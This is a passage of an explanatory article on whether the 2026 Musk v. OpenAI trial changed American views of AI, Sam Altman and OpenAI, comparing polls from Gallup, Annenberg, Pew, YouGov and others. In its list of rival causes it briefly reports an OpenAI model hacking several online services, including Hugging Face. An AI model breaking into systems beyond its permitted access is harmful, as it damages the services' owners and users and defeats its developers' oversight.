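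Many Americans also had no opinion of Altman to change. In a poll of 2,000 adults on 21–23 April, just before the trial, 31% were not familiar with him and 24% were neutral, while 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). The affair could still have had a large effect, since people who have barely heard of someone may be easily swayed by the first thing they learn about him.

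The trial may also have been good for the public, even if it was bad for the companies. O'Brien (2026) pointed out in *The OpenAI trial offered clues but no verdict* that the evidence showed how powerful people were privately discussing the cost of AI nearly a decade ago. Field described an email from March 2015 in which Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to sign a letter calling for a new federal agency for AI safety. Nadella preferred government funding for research, and Altman promptly agreed to change the letter. Voters deciding how to regulate AI have good reason to want to know this. If they trust AI executives less because they learned something true about them, that loss of trust hurts the executives but does not obviously hurt anyone else.

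### What the polls show

Americans had soured on AI well before the trial. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey conducted with Bentley University, found a similar change. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level. The share who said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

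These figures do not show that the trial changed public opinion. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May, during the trial, but finished the day before Altman testified. The previous survey was a year earlier, so other news in between could explain the change. The question also covered all businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets.

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It reports surveys of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, differences in who answered can't explain much of any change in the results. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true changes that would fit the data.

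| View | February–March | June–July | Change in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

The first two changes are small enough to be chance. If events between the two surveys made Americans more pessimistic about AI overall, the effect was probably less than about 2.4 points. The trial could still have had a bigger effect if good news about AI offset it, but it is hard to think of any such news.

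Opposition to data centres rose sharply among both Republicans (from 39% to 54%) and Democrats (from 57% to 69%). The trial is an unlikely cause, because people who had lost faith in AI's leaders would probably also have become more pessimistic about AI or more supportive of regulation, and there was little sign of either. People have more immediate reasons to oppose a data centre near their home, such as electricity bills.

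Annenberg's respondents did not report hearing more about AI after the trial. The share who had heard "a great deal" was 27% in the spring and 23% in the summer.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, five weeks after the verdict. It had also been 52% in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose more, from 47% to 55%, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), but their concern had been rising since 2022.

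Pew Research Center (2026) carried out the interviews for another survey in February, before the trial, but published the results on 17 June, after it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported the survey's finding that 59% of adults distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. That figure would be a good baseline if Pew asked the question again.

The two polls closest to the trial's end, both by YouGov, found much the same level of concern about the pace of AI development. *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reports that 71% of Americans polled on 9–11 May thought AI was developing too fast. *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) gives a figure of 65% for 29 May–1 June. The answers in the first poll add up to 100% and those in the second to only 88%, presumably because the second let people say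 they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said "too quickly".

### Did Altman become "the most hated"?

YouGov regularly asks between 1,100 and 1,500 American adults whether they have heard of Altman and whether they like him, according to its *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker*. In mid-May, YouGov reported that 46% had heard of him and 11% liked him. By late August, 57% had heard of him, with 16% liking him, 26% disliking him and 15% neutral, according to YouGov's *Sam Altman*.

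Altman became better known without becoming less popular among people who knew of him. About 24% of them liked him in YouGov's earlier figures and 28% in the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. YouGov published the figures without interview dates, so the later ones could reflect the trial or other news over the summer. Either way, Musk's prediction looks wrong, since more than four in ten Americans still hadn't heard of Altman.

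Comparing polls by different organisations is risky. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, released a poll in June 2025 in which 2% of people had a "very favorable" opinion of Altman. In another poll for the same group in January 2026, the figure was 8% (Tech Oversight Project (2026)). Support is unlikely to have quadrupled in seven months, so the polls probably used different methods.

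Musk was already so famous that the trial was less likely to change his image. In late May, YouGov listed him as known to 96% of Americans and liked by 29%, but one reading can't show whether the trial hurt him.

In August, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Nadella led with 35%, followed by Altman with 31% and Musk with 30%, according to TechSpot. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had not been on trial, got 24%. At least 65% of respondents distrusted each of the nine. Altman might have done worse if the trial had damaged him in particular, but without an earlier poll it is impossible to tell whether his rating had fallen.

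### Separating the trial from everything else

Even a clear fall in trust after May would have had several possible causes:

- **Data centres:** Opposition grew through the spring and summer. In August Altman admitted, "Clearly, people hate data centers", in the words Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, reported.
- **Jobs:** Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.
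- **Harm to users:** Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT and the 42-state investigation both made the news in June.
- **The July security breach:** An OpenAI model hacked several online services, including Hugging Face. OpenAI later slowed the release of its Astra model because of its "critical" cyber abilities.
- **The September warnings:** These included Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Altman's message to staff about slowing OpenAI's work.

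Pew finished its June survey before the breach, but Annenberg was still interviewing people in July. The September warnings came too late to affect either survey.

Researchers could use daily polls to isolate the trial's effect. The research firm Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing", according to Laughlin (2026). A researcher could compare trust in OpenAI just before and just after Altman's testimony, then check whether trust in Anthropic changed over the same days. If only OpenAI's rating fell, the trial would be a likely cause. Testing whether the trial hurt the whole industry would require comparing AI companies with companies in other industries. Morning Consult's 2026 report doesn't show the trial's effect, because most of its data stops on 30 April.

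An experiment would show more clearly how the testimony itself affects people who see it. Researchers could show Murati's and Sutskever's evidence to a random half of a group and an unrelated news story to the rest, then ask everyone how much they trust AI companies. This would not measure how many people saw the evidence in May.

Nobody seems to have published a study of either kind. Ordinary polls could easily miss a modest effect. If a fifth of adults followed the trial and a tenth of those lost trust in AI companies, trust would fall by 2 percentage points nationally. To detect that reliably, a pollster would need nearly 10,000 people in each of two separate surveys.

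### Did people stop using or funding OpenAI?

Americans reported using AI less after the trial. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are probably too large to be due to chance. Near-daily use fell from 25% to 14% among adults under 30, perhaps partly because students were on holiday, but it also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over.

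Few of these people probably gave up AI because of Altman, since the same surveys found no increase in pessimism about AI. Annenberg asked about AI in general, so its figures don't show whether people stopped using ChatGPT, which 44% of American adults used in February, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI had reportedly missed some user targets by June, but its revenue was about 75% higher in the third quarter than in the first, so any customers it lost over the trial did not stop it growing quickly. That revenue comes from businesses and individuals worldwide, while the polls cover only American adults.

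Investors were also willing to pay more for OpenAI after the trial. Three days after the verdict, AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the company as still on track for one of the largest IPOs in history, and the price investors agreed to in November was well above the price in March. The reported reasons for its later trouble raising money did not include the trial. Some investors complained that its finances were opaque, which is also a concern about candour, but they were asking for better accounts rather than a more trustworthy chief executive.
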